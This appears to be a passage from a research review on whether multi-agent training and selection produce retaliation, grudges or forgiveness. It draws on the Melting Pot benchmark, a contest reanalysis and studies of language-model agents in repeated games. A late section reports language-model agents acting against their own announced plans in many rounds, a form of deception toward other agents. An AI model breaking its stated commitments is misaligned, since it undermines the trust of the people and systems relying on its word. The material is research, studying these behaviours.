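| Payoff minimisers teach a target to yield in Chicken | One small experiment by Lauffer and colleagues |
| Payoff minimisers and gap maximisers teach a target to stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Reasoning from the payoffs |
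| In long matches, exploiters favour prompt retaliation but not grudges | Mostly reasoning, with some support from the agents that learned Tit for Tat when Grim was available |
| Exploiter rounds make a learner more likely to hold a grudge | No experiment has tested this directly |

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one learner, each against a different kind of exploiter, and giving a control copy the same amount of training without exploiters. They would then pair each copy with a partner that defects twice in a row and returns to cooperation, but responds to any later defection by the copy, so that simple exploitation couldn't be mistaken for a grudge.

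## What the Melting Pot benchmark shows about retaliation

Melting Pot is DeepMind's collection of games for testing how trained agents behave with partners they have never met. Some of those partners keep punishing indefinitely once provoked, some punish for a fixed time, and some cooperate only after another player has punished them. But the designers wrote these reactions themselves, and the benchmark scores agents by the points they earn. It is therefore better evidence of whether agents can do well with retaliators than of whether training produces them.

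### How Melting Pot tests agents

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, define each test, or scenario, as a game combined with a set of ready-made players, the background population. The agents under test form the focal population. Their developers can train them in the game for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test, when their weights no longer change. The score is:

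(sum of the focal players' total rewards) / (number of focal players)

Melting Pot scores only the focal agents' rewards, not the background players'. In some scenarios a few focal agents join a large background group, and in others the focal agents are the majority. The 2021 version also included a test in which every player was a copy of the same policy. A group of grim-trigger agents, which cooperate until another player defects and then defect permanently, could do well in that test as long as none of them defected by mistake.

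Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

### The built-in retaliators

In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, players walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" resources, then fire a beam at another player to play a round. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, but a move can mix cooperation and defection. Each player starts a round with one resource of each kind, so a player who picks up five cooperate resources plays 6/7 cooperation and 1/7 defection. Two such players get 2.84 points each, instead of the 3 they would get for pure cooperation. In the two-player version, trained agents usually play more than 50 rounds per episode.

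The background players in this version include:

- a hair-trigger grim player, which plays Grim
- a two-strikes grim player, which ignores the first defection
- a Tit for Tat player, and another that sometimes defects by mistake
- a bully that defects until its partner punishes it, then plays Tit for Tat, with or without mistakes

In the eight-player version, some grim players allow up to three strikes. Once provoked, they defect against everybody, so one focal agent's defection can end their cooperation with the others too.

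Coins, Melting Pot's version of the Coin Game, has retaliators that forgive. Four kinds of background player punish a partner for taking coins of their colour:

| Background player | Offence that triggers punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Generous reciprocator | Three of its coins within 150 steps | 150 steps of defection |
| Harsh reciprocator | One of its coins | 100 steps of defection |
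| Generous strong reciprocator | Three of its coins within 150 steps | 75 steps of "spite", then 75 of defection |
| Harsh strong reciprocator | One of its coins | 50 steps of "spite", then 50 of defection |

When defecting, these players take every coin regardless of colour. In the "spiteful" state, they go after the offender's coins first, even if this means passing up other coins. This is costly punishment rather than spite in the sense used so far, because an offence triggers it. The harsh strong reciprocator returns to cooperation only if the offender has stopped.

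The designers built complex behaviours like these with a method they call a puppet. They trained a neural network to pursue whichever goal it received, such as collecting one kind of resource, and switched the goal at random during training. During play, a short Python script chose the goal using rules such as "if this event happens, start that behaviour". A grim player built this way needs only a script that counts defections and changes the goal. The network learned how to move and collect things, but people decided when the player would retaliate and for how long. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) add in *Melting Pot Contest* that the designers ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed players and rejected those that didn't behave as intended.

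### What the scores can't separate

Suppose four simple strategies each play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against four of the background players, using pure moves. Their totals are:

| Background player | Always-cooperate | Tit for Tat | Grim | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 150 | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| Defector | 0 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Hair-trigger grim player | 150 | 150 | 150 | 54 |
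| Tit for Tat player | 150 | 150 | 150 | 54 |
| Average | 112.5 | 124.75 | 124.75 | 102 |

Tit for Tat and Grim get the same score in every row. An agent scores better against the grim and Tit for Tat players if it doesn't provoke them, but an agent that never provokes anyone may be forgiving, vengeful or unable to retaliate.

Other scenarios do penalise grudges. If a Tit for Tat player defects by mistake in round 25, an agent that ignores the mistake ends with 147 points, Tit for Tat with 137 and Grim with 101. Like the frozen bully described earlier, the bully here rewards agents that punish it and then stop, and Grim gets only about 1 point a round against it. But a low score could have other causes. A forgiving agent that collected resources slowly and so completed only 35 rounds would also end with about 101 points, and only a record of its moves would distinguish it from Grim.

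### What the baseline agents learned

Agapiou and colleagues tested three standard learning methods. For each game, they trained a small population of agents for a billion steps per agent. The population usually had one agent per player slot, but it had five in Coins and most of the two-player games. The agents played only each other and all kept learning, so they never faced the frozen past versions or exploiters found in a league.

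None of these populations learned to cooperate in Coins. The benchmark's summary scores hid this failure. They usually run from 0 for an agent acting at random to 1 for an agent trained directly on the test scenario, and in Coins the random agent lost so many points that constant defectors looked good by comparison. The researchers discovered the problem by watching the agents play. Because these agents defected whatever happened, we can't use the Coins results to judge whether training would have made them forgiving.

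The researchers also trained versions of the agents on the group's average reward. These versions did worse overall than self-interested agents, but they did best in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and were the only ones that clearly beat random play in Clean Up, the orchard game that Wang and colleagues also used. Sharing rewards gives agents less reason to defect, and therefore less reason to retaliate, so these better scores aren't evidence of successful deterrence.

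### Zapping as punishment

Several games include a beam that agents can use to "zap" each other. In Clean Up, a hit removes a player for 50 steps. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if everyone plants the same colour. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Players also take on the colour of the berries they last planted, so an agent can often see who has broken a convention without having to remember it.

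Agapiou and colleagues note that agents can use this beam either to punish or to compete for berries. In Commons Harvest, where overpicking destroys the apples, they recommend zapping greedy visitors that come too close to a patch. This is prevention, because the visitor may not have taken anything yet. So counting zaps can't measure retaliation without a record of what each target did beforehand.

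Zapping can also be a mistake. In one Clean Up scenario, the background players eat for the first 200 steps and then start cleaning. The designers warn that some focal populations might conclude that nobody will ever clean, and become too focused on punishment to score well.

The way the designers trained some hostile background players is more informative about population training. For Commons Harvest and the land-claiming game Territory, they wanted players that attacked readily but still pursued the game's ordinary rewards. They gave some members of a training population extra reward for zapping, then used other members that had also become aggressive without receiving that reward.

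An agent's partners can therefore make it more aggressive without any change to its own reward. But the designers wanted useful test opponents and didn't investigate why this happened. The agents may have learned to retaliate, to strike first, or to zap anyone nearby.

### The 2023 contest

The contest described by Trivedi and colleagues used four games: the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and a version of Territory in which players start in separate rooms. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 new ones. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best earlier baseline.

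The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote its policies by hand. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives the rules or rewards that five leading teams used in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Team | Approach | Did it include retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written; collects defect resources if any are visible | No, it ignores what others did |
| monkey_king | Hand-written; cooperates, then defects after repeated defections (limit set to 5) | Yes, with no rule for returning to cooperation |
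| rookie | Each player commits to cooperating or defecting when it enters | No |
| Tess-v1 | Trained with extra reward for cooperating | Not rewarded |
| MeltingTeam | Trained with 3 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for anything else | Not rewarded |

People designed the only clearly retaliatory behavior in this table. The winner did poorly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and made up for it elsewhere, so its overall rank is weak evidence of how well its approach worked with grim partners. The rookie team thought the grim players made defection more attractive, although the designers had intended those players to reward cooperation. MeltingTeam trained with the public background players as partners, but this didn't help much and slowed training.

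In Allelopathic Harvest, the team Tess-v1 rewarded agents for planting red berries and for zapping anyone who planted another colour. After some training, nobody planted other colours, and the agents forgot the value of zapping. The team then trained four learners alongside 12 agents that acted at random and so kept breaking the rule. This is one team's informal observation, but the unused punishment faded instead of becoming a permanent threat, which fits the earlier argument that punishment drifts when nobody triggers it.

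Some teams also wrote policies that treated strangers worse than their own copies. In Territory, Marlshmallows' agents began with a fixed sequence of moves, treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as an outsider, and attacked outsiders when they could. This is a hand-written version of the handshake that evolved in TF1. Videos from the contest show two focal agents killing the only background player and then sharing its territory. This, like the beam-firing in Gathering, seems to be competition rather than retaliation.

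This kind of harm could improve a team's rank because the score did not include the background players' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players with low scores, especially when the teams' policies were hand-written. In hindsight, they recommend using several measures of social welfare.

### Ability profiles from the contest scores

In 2025, researchers reanalysed the contest to estimate each entry's social abilities, including reciprocity and forgiveness. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used labels that the organisers had given each scenario, which state whether it requires a particular ability. They kept seven labels and modelled an entry's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a product of seven numbers:

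expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

λ_j is the entry's estimated level of ability j if the scenario requires that ability, and otherwise the entry's base chance, which is the same for all seven abilities. For example, in a scenario that requires only forgiveness, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a forgiveness level of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37. If its forgiveness level were 0.95, its expected score would be about 0.70.

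The entries did not differ significantly in forgiveness. Some lower-ranked entries had significantly higher reciprocity than some higher-ranked ones, and the top entries had the highest base chances. Tešić and colleagues conclude that some leading teams probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter.

These results are weak evidence about retaliation. The model estimates forgiveness from an agent's points, so an agent that never noticed an offence could appear forgiving. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios, which makes real differences hard to detect. The sanctioning and teaching labels applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the researchers kept only teaching, and the analysis has no separate estimate of how well an entry punished.

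### Newer test suites

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers 20 mixed-motive environments, including a group about reciprocity and one with graduated sanctions. Agents choose how much of an endowment to contribute, so they can cooperate to varying degrees. The environments also have their own rules for trust and reciprocity, which change payoffs based on past behaviour.

Pant and Yu audited these environments by inserting defections at chosen times. All agents contributed 50% of their endowments except one, which defected throughout, early on, from a chosen point until the end, or only at the final step. In another version, this agent gradually reduced its contribution over the last fifth of the episode. Pant and Yu then checked whether it gained while its partners lost. This never happened in 504 tests of switching to defection partway through. It happened with the gradual reduction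 in 6 of the 20 environments, but the agent gained at most 0.41%.

This timing is useful for studying retaliation, but the partners in the audit keep contributing 50% whatever happens. The audit therefore tests whether the environment's rules punish defection, not whether trained agents would.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a similar contest for language-model agents, which also tests cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

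### A test that would measure retaliation

Melting Pot's games could support a direct test of retaliation if researchers recorded moves as well as points. They would take trained agents that cooperate with each other, freeze their weights, and proceed as follows:

1. **Insert an offence.** Force one agent to defect once, or twice in a row, and then to cooperate for the rest of the episode. Run the same episode without the forced defection as a control. Another control should use a harmless surprise, such as having the partner stand still, because an agent might defect after anything unusual.
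2. **Count the response.** Add up how much more often the other agent defects in each later round than it does in the control.
3. **Vary the cost.** Add a beam that takes points from its target, at a price that the agents can see and that changes between episodes.
4. **Remove the future.** Have the offence occur just before an announced ending, with time for one last zap and nobody else watching.

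If there were two forced defections, with 30 rounds left after the first, the count in step 2 would be 1 for Win-Stay Lose-Shift, 4/3 on average for Generous Tit for Tat, 2 for Tit for Tat and 30 for Grim. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers would also have to decide how much defection in a mixed move counts as defecting.

A long count could still reflect exploitation rather than lasting retaliation. The beam removes this ambiguity if using it earns no direct reward. The agents would need to train with the beam, its changing penalty and announced endings, or they couldn't be expected to have learned how to respond to them.

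The most points an agent will give up to zap an offender should then reveal its motive. Suppose one zap would restore cooperation, which is worth 2 extra points in each remaining round. A tactical agent should give up as many as 20 points with ten rounds left, 2 points with one round left, and none at the end. An agent that values revenge should still give up some points at the end, but not if it would lose too many. An agent that zaps offenders no matter how many points it loses is more likely following a habit.

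To find out what population training contributes, researchers would run the test on agents that differ only in how they trained, for example with or without frozen past versions, exploiters or copying between ranked agents. Earlier studies have done parts of this:

| Study | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Forced one price cut and followed prices until they recovered | Costly punishment and a known ending |
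| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Added a favourable surprise, which drew much the same response | The same |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | Counted how often agents defected after a partner's defection | A direct test of forgiveness |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Varied the net cost of punishing during training | Forced offences after training, and a known ending |
| Pant and Yu | Inserted defections at different times, including the last step | Partners that could react |

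None of them let trained agents give up reward to punish an offender they could not interact with again, so none could test whether the agents were disposed to take revenge.

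## Retaliation in populations of language-model agents

Unlike networks trained from scratch, such as Baker's, language models learn about revenge, forgiveness and Tit for Tat from human text before they play any game. So when a language model retaliates, it may only be imitating what people do or recommend.

It also matters what kind of experiment produced the retaliation. Three kinds are easy to confuse, because all of them report how often agents cooperate or punish in a repeated game:

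- **Observation.** Researchers put a finished model into a game and record what it does. This involves no selection.
- **Selection of strategies or prompts.** The model's weights stay fixed, but successful strategies or instructions spread over several generations.
- **Weight training.** Rewards from play with other agents change the model itself.

### Strategies that models write

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. One style added a round of self-criticism, and another disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then roughly followed Tit for Tat. The aggressive ones typically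 opened with defection.

The researchers then ran 12 agents through a Moran process, the birth-and-death model that Knight and colleagues used. Each agent had an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and played each 1,000-round match with a random strategy of that type. A run ended when only one attitude remained.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents when the runs used the plainest prompt and started with four agents of each attitude. If attitude made no difference, the share would be 33%.

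| Model | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% |

Selection usually worked against aggression, but noise made aggressive outcomes more common in all 12 of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and there was noise, between 52% and 77% of runs ended with only aggressive agents, compared with the 67% expected by chance alone.

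Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, since an opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one. Their payoffs point to a second cause, that cooperative strategies punish one another's accidents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the plainest prompt, noise barely changed what an aggressive strategy earned against cooperative ones (1.42 points a round without noise, 1.45 with it), but it cut what cooperative strategies earned against each other from 2.99 to 2.07.

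Simple strategies give a scale for judging that fall. The last three rows below are calculated for two copies of each strategy when every move has a 10% chance of flipping:

| Pair | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cooperative, plainest prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative, plainest prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative, disguised game | 2.64 | 2.51 |
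| Always-cooperate | 3 | 2.89 |
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 2.25 |
| Grudger | 3 | about 1.3 |

GPT-4o's cooperative strategies recovered from accidents better than Tit for Tat would have, and Claude's recovered worse. Some of Claude's strategies therefore probably retaliated for longer than Tit for Tat does. Claude's strategies also often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which could have prolonged conflicts that began by accident. They coped with noise much better when the prompt disguised the game, so their severity depended partly on how the prompt described the situation.

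Willis and colleagues had each agent draw a new strategy from its set for every match, to avoid selection within a set. Selection therefore couldn't remove the population's harshest strategies, although it might otherwise be expected to in these conditions. The experiment shows whether selection favours cooperative agents that retaliate over aggressive ones, but not whether it favours short punishments over grudges.

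The newer models also wrote cooperative strategies that reciprocated closely. In Zúñiga Bolívar's noiseless matches, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies cooperated with its cooperative ones in 29.7% of rounds, and the cooperative ones cooperated in 29.8%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 2.5% and 2.6%. The rates were just as close for both Gemini models. Tit for Tat would produce such similar rates, since it cooperates in at most one more round than its opponent. Strategies that hold permanent grudges could also produce them if the aggressive side stopped cooperating for good as well.

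According to Zúñiga Bolívar, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* found a similar difference between companies, with Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative. Models in that study chose each move themselves, which makes it less likely that the difference comes only from how they write code. This was a concern in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, where each company's own model turned its strategies into programs. The company is still an unreliable guide to a model's behaviour, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed considerably.

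Zúñiga Bolívar also describes a later study by Willis and colleagues that used hundreds of agents and cultural evolution. In that study, newer models made group outcomes worse. It isn't clear whether the larger population or the different form of selection explains the contrast.

### Advice that passes between generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection to the strategies that agents followed. Twelve copies of one model each wrote a strategy for a donation game and then played twelve rounds. In each round, half the agents were donors, and each recipient got twice what its donor gave up. The six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote modified versions, and joined them in the next generation. The researchers ran this ten-generation process five times per model.

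No agent met the same partner twice. A donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and how much that recipient's partner had given in the round before, going back at most three rounds. Agents could therefore punish someone for treating others badly, but they couldn't avenge an offence against themselves or gain from the offender's later improvement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o's became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's changed little on average. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation shows how harshly its agents treated a recipient who gave little. Under this strategy, a donor gives 81% of its resources if the recipient and the two earlier donors in the chain all gave 62%, but only 25% if the recipient gave nothing. The penalty depends mostly on the recipient's latest donation, so a recipient that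 becomes generous again regains most of the support in the next round.

In a second version, a donor could instead spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large fall |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rise |

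The model that punished most did worst. Claude's populations did better, although they punished in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The agents may have become more generous because of the threat of punishment alone, or because the prompt warned that others might punish them. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, so five runs are too few to settle this.

Selection probably didn't cause Gemini's frequent punishment. Ranking agents against each other can reward harming others, but here each unit spent on punishment lowered the average of the other 11 agents by only 2/11, or about 0.18 units. Punishing therefore made an agent less likely to survive unless the target was a close rival for the last surviving place. The punishment rates also combine all of each model's encounters, so they can't show whether punishment became more or less common over the generations.

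Selection may have contributed little even to the trend in generosity. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model shifts every strategy it rewrites in the same direction, the population will drift that way regardless of which agents survive. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run, so selection probably contributed as well. A control run with randomly chosen survivors would show how much selection contributed.

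### Training the weights

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams. One copy acted as chief executive and hired up to eight others as specialists. All the copies used the same weights, and training reinforced everything they did according to the whole team's reward. The tasks included software, science and finance. The researchers periodically tested the model on games that weren't part of its training.

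One of these was a public goods game, in which players decide how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. Without punishment, contributions changed greatly over the course of training:

| Training step | Average contribution without punishment |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 50% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 186–200 | 50–53% |

When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% at every checkpoint. They were already that high at step 50, so later training didn't create this response to punishment. We can't tell from the contributions how often agents punished one another, because either frequent fines or a threat that nobody carried out could have produced them.

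The drop at step 150 could involve a mild form of retaliation. Agents began generously at every checkpoint, but from step 150 onwards giving tended to collapse during the game. Nobody contributed in the last round in 71% of these runs, compared with 23% at step 100. The agents may have become quicker to stop giving once others gave less, or more inclined to stop as the end approached. Forcing one player to give nothing in an early round would help separate these explanations.

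Spiteful behaviour fell in another test, in which agents could spend tokens against a rival team. They spent 56% of their tokens this way at step 50, about 2% at steps 150 to 165, and 10–12% at steps 180 to 200. Training on a shared reward didn't make this model steadily more hostile to outsiders. But Zarov and colleagues had no comparison model that trained alone on the same tasks, so the shared reward may not have caused any of these changes.

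Team training is also a poor test of selection for retaliation, because an agent that hindered a teammate would usually lower its own reward, and play in the public goods game never changed the models' weights. Training on individual rewards in mixed-motive games is a better test. It made models more opportunistic in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* and more selfish in the experiment by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, but neither result shows that rewards make a model hold grudges.

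Rewarding only the final result may also be too imprecise to shape retaliation much. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes training models on games in which players hide their roles and try to influence a vote. Rewarding only wins and losses didn't reliably teach the models to play well, because the signal was sparse and noisy. Training worked better when it also used signals about how well a model read and influenced other players. The benefits of retaliation often come long after the act, so retaliation could be just as hard to learn from the final result alone.

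### Two observations that seem to conflict

Fully trained models retaliate only some of the time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game. Four copies of a model played ten rounds together, and after each round a player could punish another by paying 1 token to deduct 3 from them. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12.

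*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found both retaliation and forgiveness in Gemini Pro agents. Two agents repeatedly chose how much to produce, and each one's profit was its own quantity times (15 minus the total quantity). They settled on the cooperative quantity of 3.75 each. In round 6, the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, and the other responded by producing 5. In round 7, the researchers cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5 as a kind of apology, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

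The profits show how much of this response was punishment. Against an opponent that produces 5.625:

| Agent's quantity | Agent's profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (keep cooperating) | 21.09 | 31.64 |
| 4.69 (most profitable) | 21.97 | 26.37 |
| 5 (what the agent chose) | 21.88 | 24.61 |

Most of the response protected the agent's own profit. By producing 5, slightly more than the most profitable quantity, the agent gave up another 0.10 of profit and reduced the opponent's profit by 1.76. This may have been a small, costly punishment, or the agent may have returned to the standard uncooperative choice, since 5 is also the Nash equilibrium quantity.

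The agent gave up more profit when it forgave. Against an opponent that produces 2.5, the most profitable quantity is 6.25, which earns 39.06, but the agent returned to 3.75 and earned 32.81. Grim would not have returned to cooperation, so this is a clear example of a model that retaliated and then cooperated again, although it is only one demonstration with one model.

The two experiments differed in almost every respect that matters for retaliation:

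| | Teo | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters | Gemini Pro |
| Players | Four | Two |
| Could the agent identify the offender? | No, punishers were anonymous | Yes |
| Did the agent have a record of the offence when it responded? | The punishment prompt listed contributions, but not punishments received | Yes |
| Way to retaliate | Pay to take tokens | Produce more, which also protected the agent's profit |

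Teo interprets the weak correlation as a lack of retaliatory reasoning. The prompt is a simpler explanation, because an agent with no record of having been punished can't retaliate for it, even if it is disposed to. Even with a record, the agent would have had to guess who punished it.

Other parts of Teo's data suggest that these models punished for reasons unrelated to revenge. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low contributors, most strongly in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. At every size, final contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it, the opposite of what happened in Avalon-M1 and in the human experiments Teo used for comparison.

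Gemini's prompt may instead have encouraged retaliation. For another game in the same paper, the agent's instructions included punishing an opponent that exploited it. If the betrayal test used similar instructions, the agent was partly doing as it was told. Yao and colleagues also report that agents, in their written reasoning, decided against punishment in the last round because it had no future benefit. Both points suggest that the agents retaliated as a tactic or because they were told to, rather than out of a vengeful disposition.

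### How far behaviour depends on the game

GPT-4's permanent defection in 2023 has not proved typical of language models. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models against 240 classic Prisoner's Dilemma strategies. The models tended not to defect first, responded when an opponent defected, and were generous. When an opponent changed strategy mid-match, they adapted within a few rounds.

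How a model behaves in a single game is a poor guide to how it behaves in general. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce what they would do before each of ten rounds. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 acted against its announcements between 0% and 61.9% of the time, and GPT-5.2 between 15.3% and 96.7%.

After each round, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. Their average trust later rose from 1.00 to 2.92, so the early broken promises didn't lead to lasting distrust. This is limited evidence of forgiveness, because a broken promise doesn't always harm anyone. In the same game, Llama-4-Maverick agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap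 one, which left the whole group better off.

### Human text as a rival explanation

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) gives a reason to think that some of these habits come from training text. Across several models, Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection, English and Chinese prompts favoured Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and French prompts often produced Tit for Tat. Selection by the game's payoffs can't explain these differences, because changing the language changes neither the payoffs nor the model's weights. Cultural patterns in the training data are a plausible cause, though a model may also understand the rules better in some languages.

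*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* supports the same conclusion. The models seemed to recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma and applied strategies they already knew, even when the prompt described a trade negotiation and avoided the language of game theory. Tit for Tat was therefore available from the start, and selection only had to preserve it.

Later fine-tuning is another possible source of the models' behavior. Willis and colleagues suggest that efforts to align models with human values made them more cooperative. Consistent with this, Teo found that Qwen models fine-tuned to follow instructions made higher opening contributions than the corresponding base models, which only continue text.

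To separate these sources from selection, researchers could train copies of one model on two versions of a repeated game. In the first, brief retaliation would restore cooperation and raise the agent's reward. In the second, partners would ignore retaliation, and each retaliatory act would lower the agent's reward. If training selects for retaliation because it raises reward, the first copy should end up retaliating more than the second. If both still retaliate equally, the behaviour more likely comes from what the model had already learned. A third copy, trained for the same length of time on tasks without other agents, would show how much the behaviour changes through further training alone.
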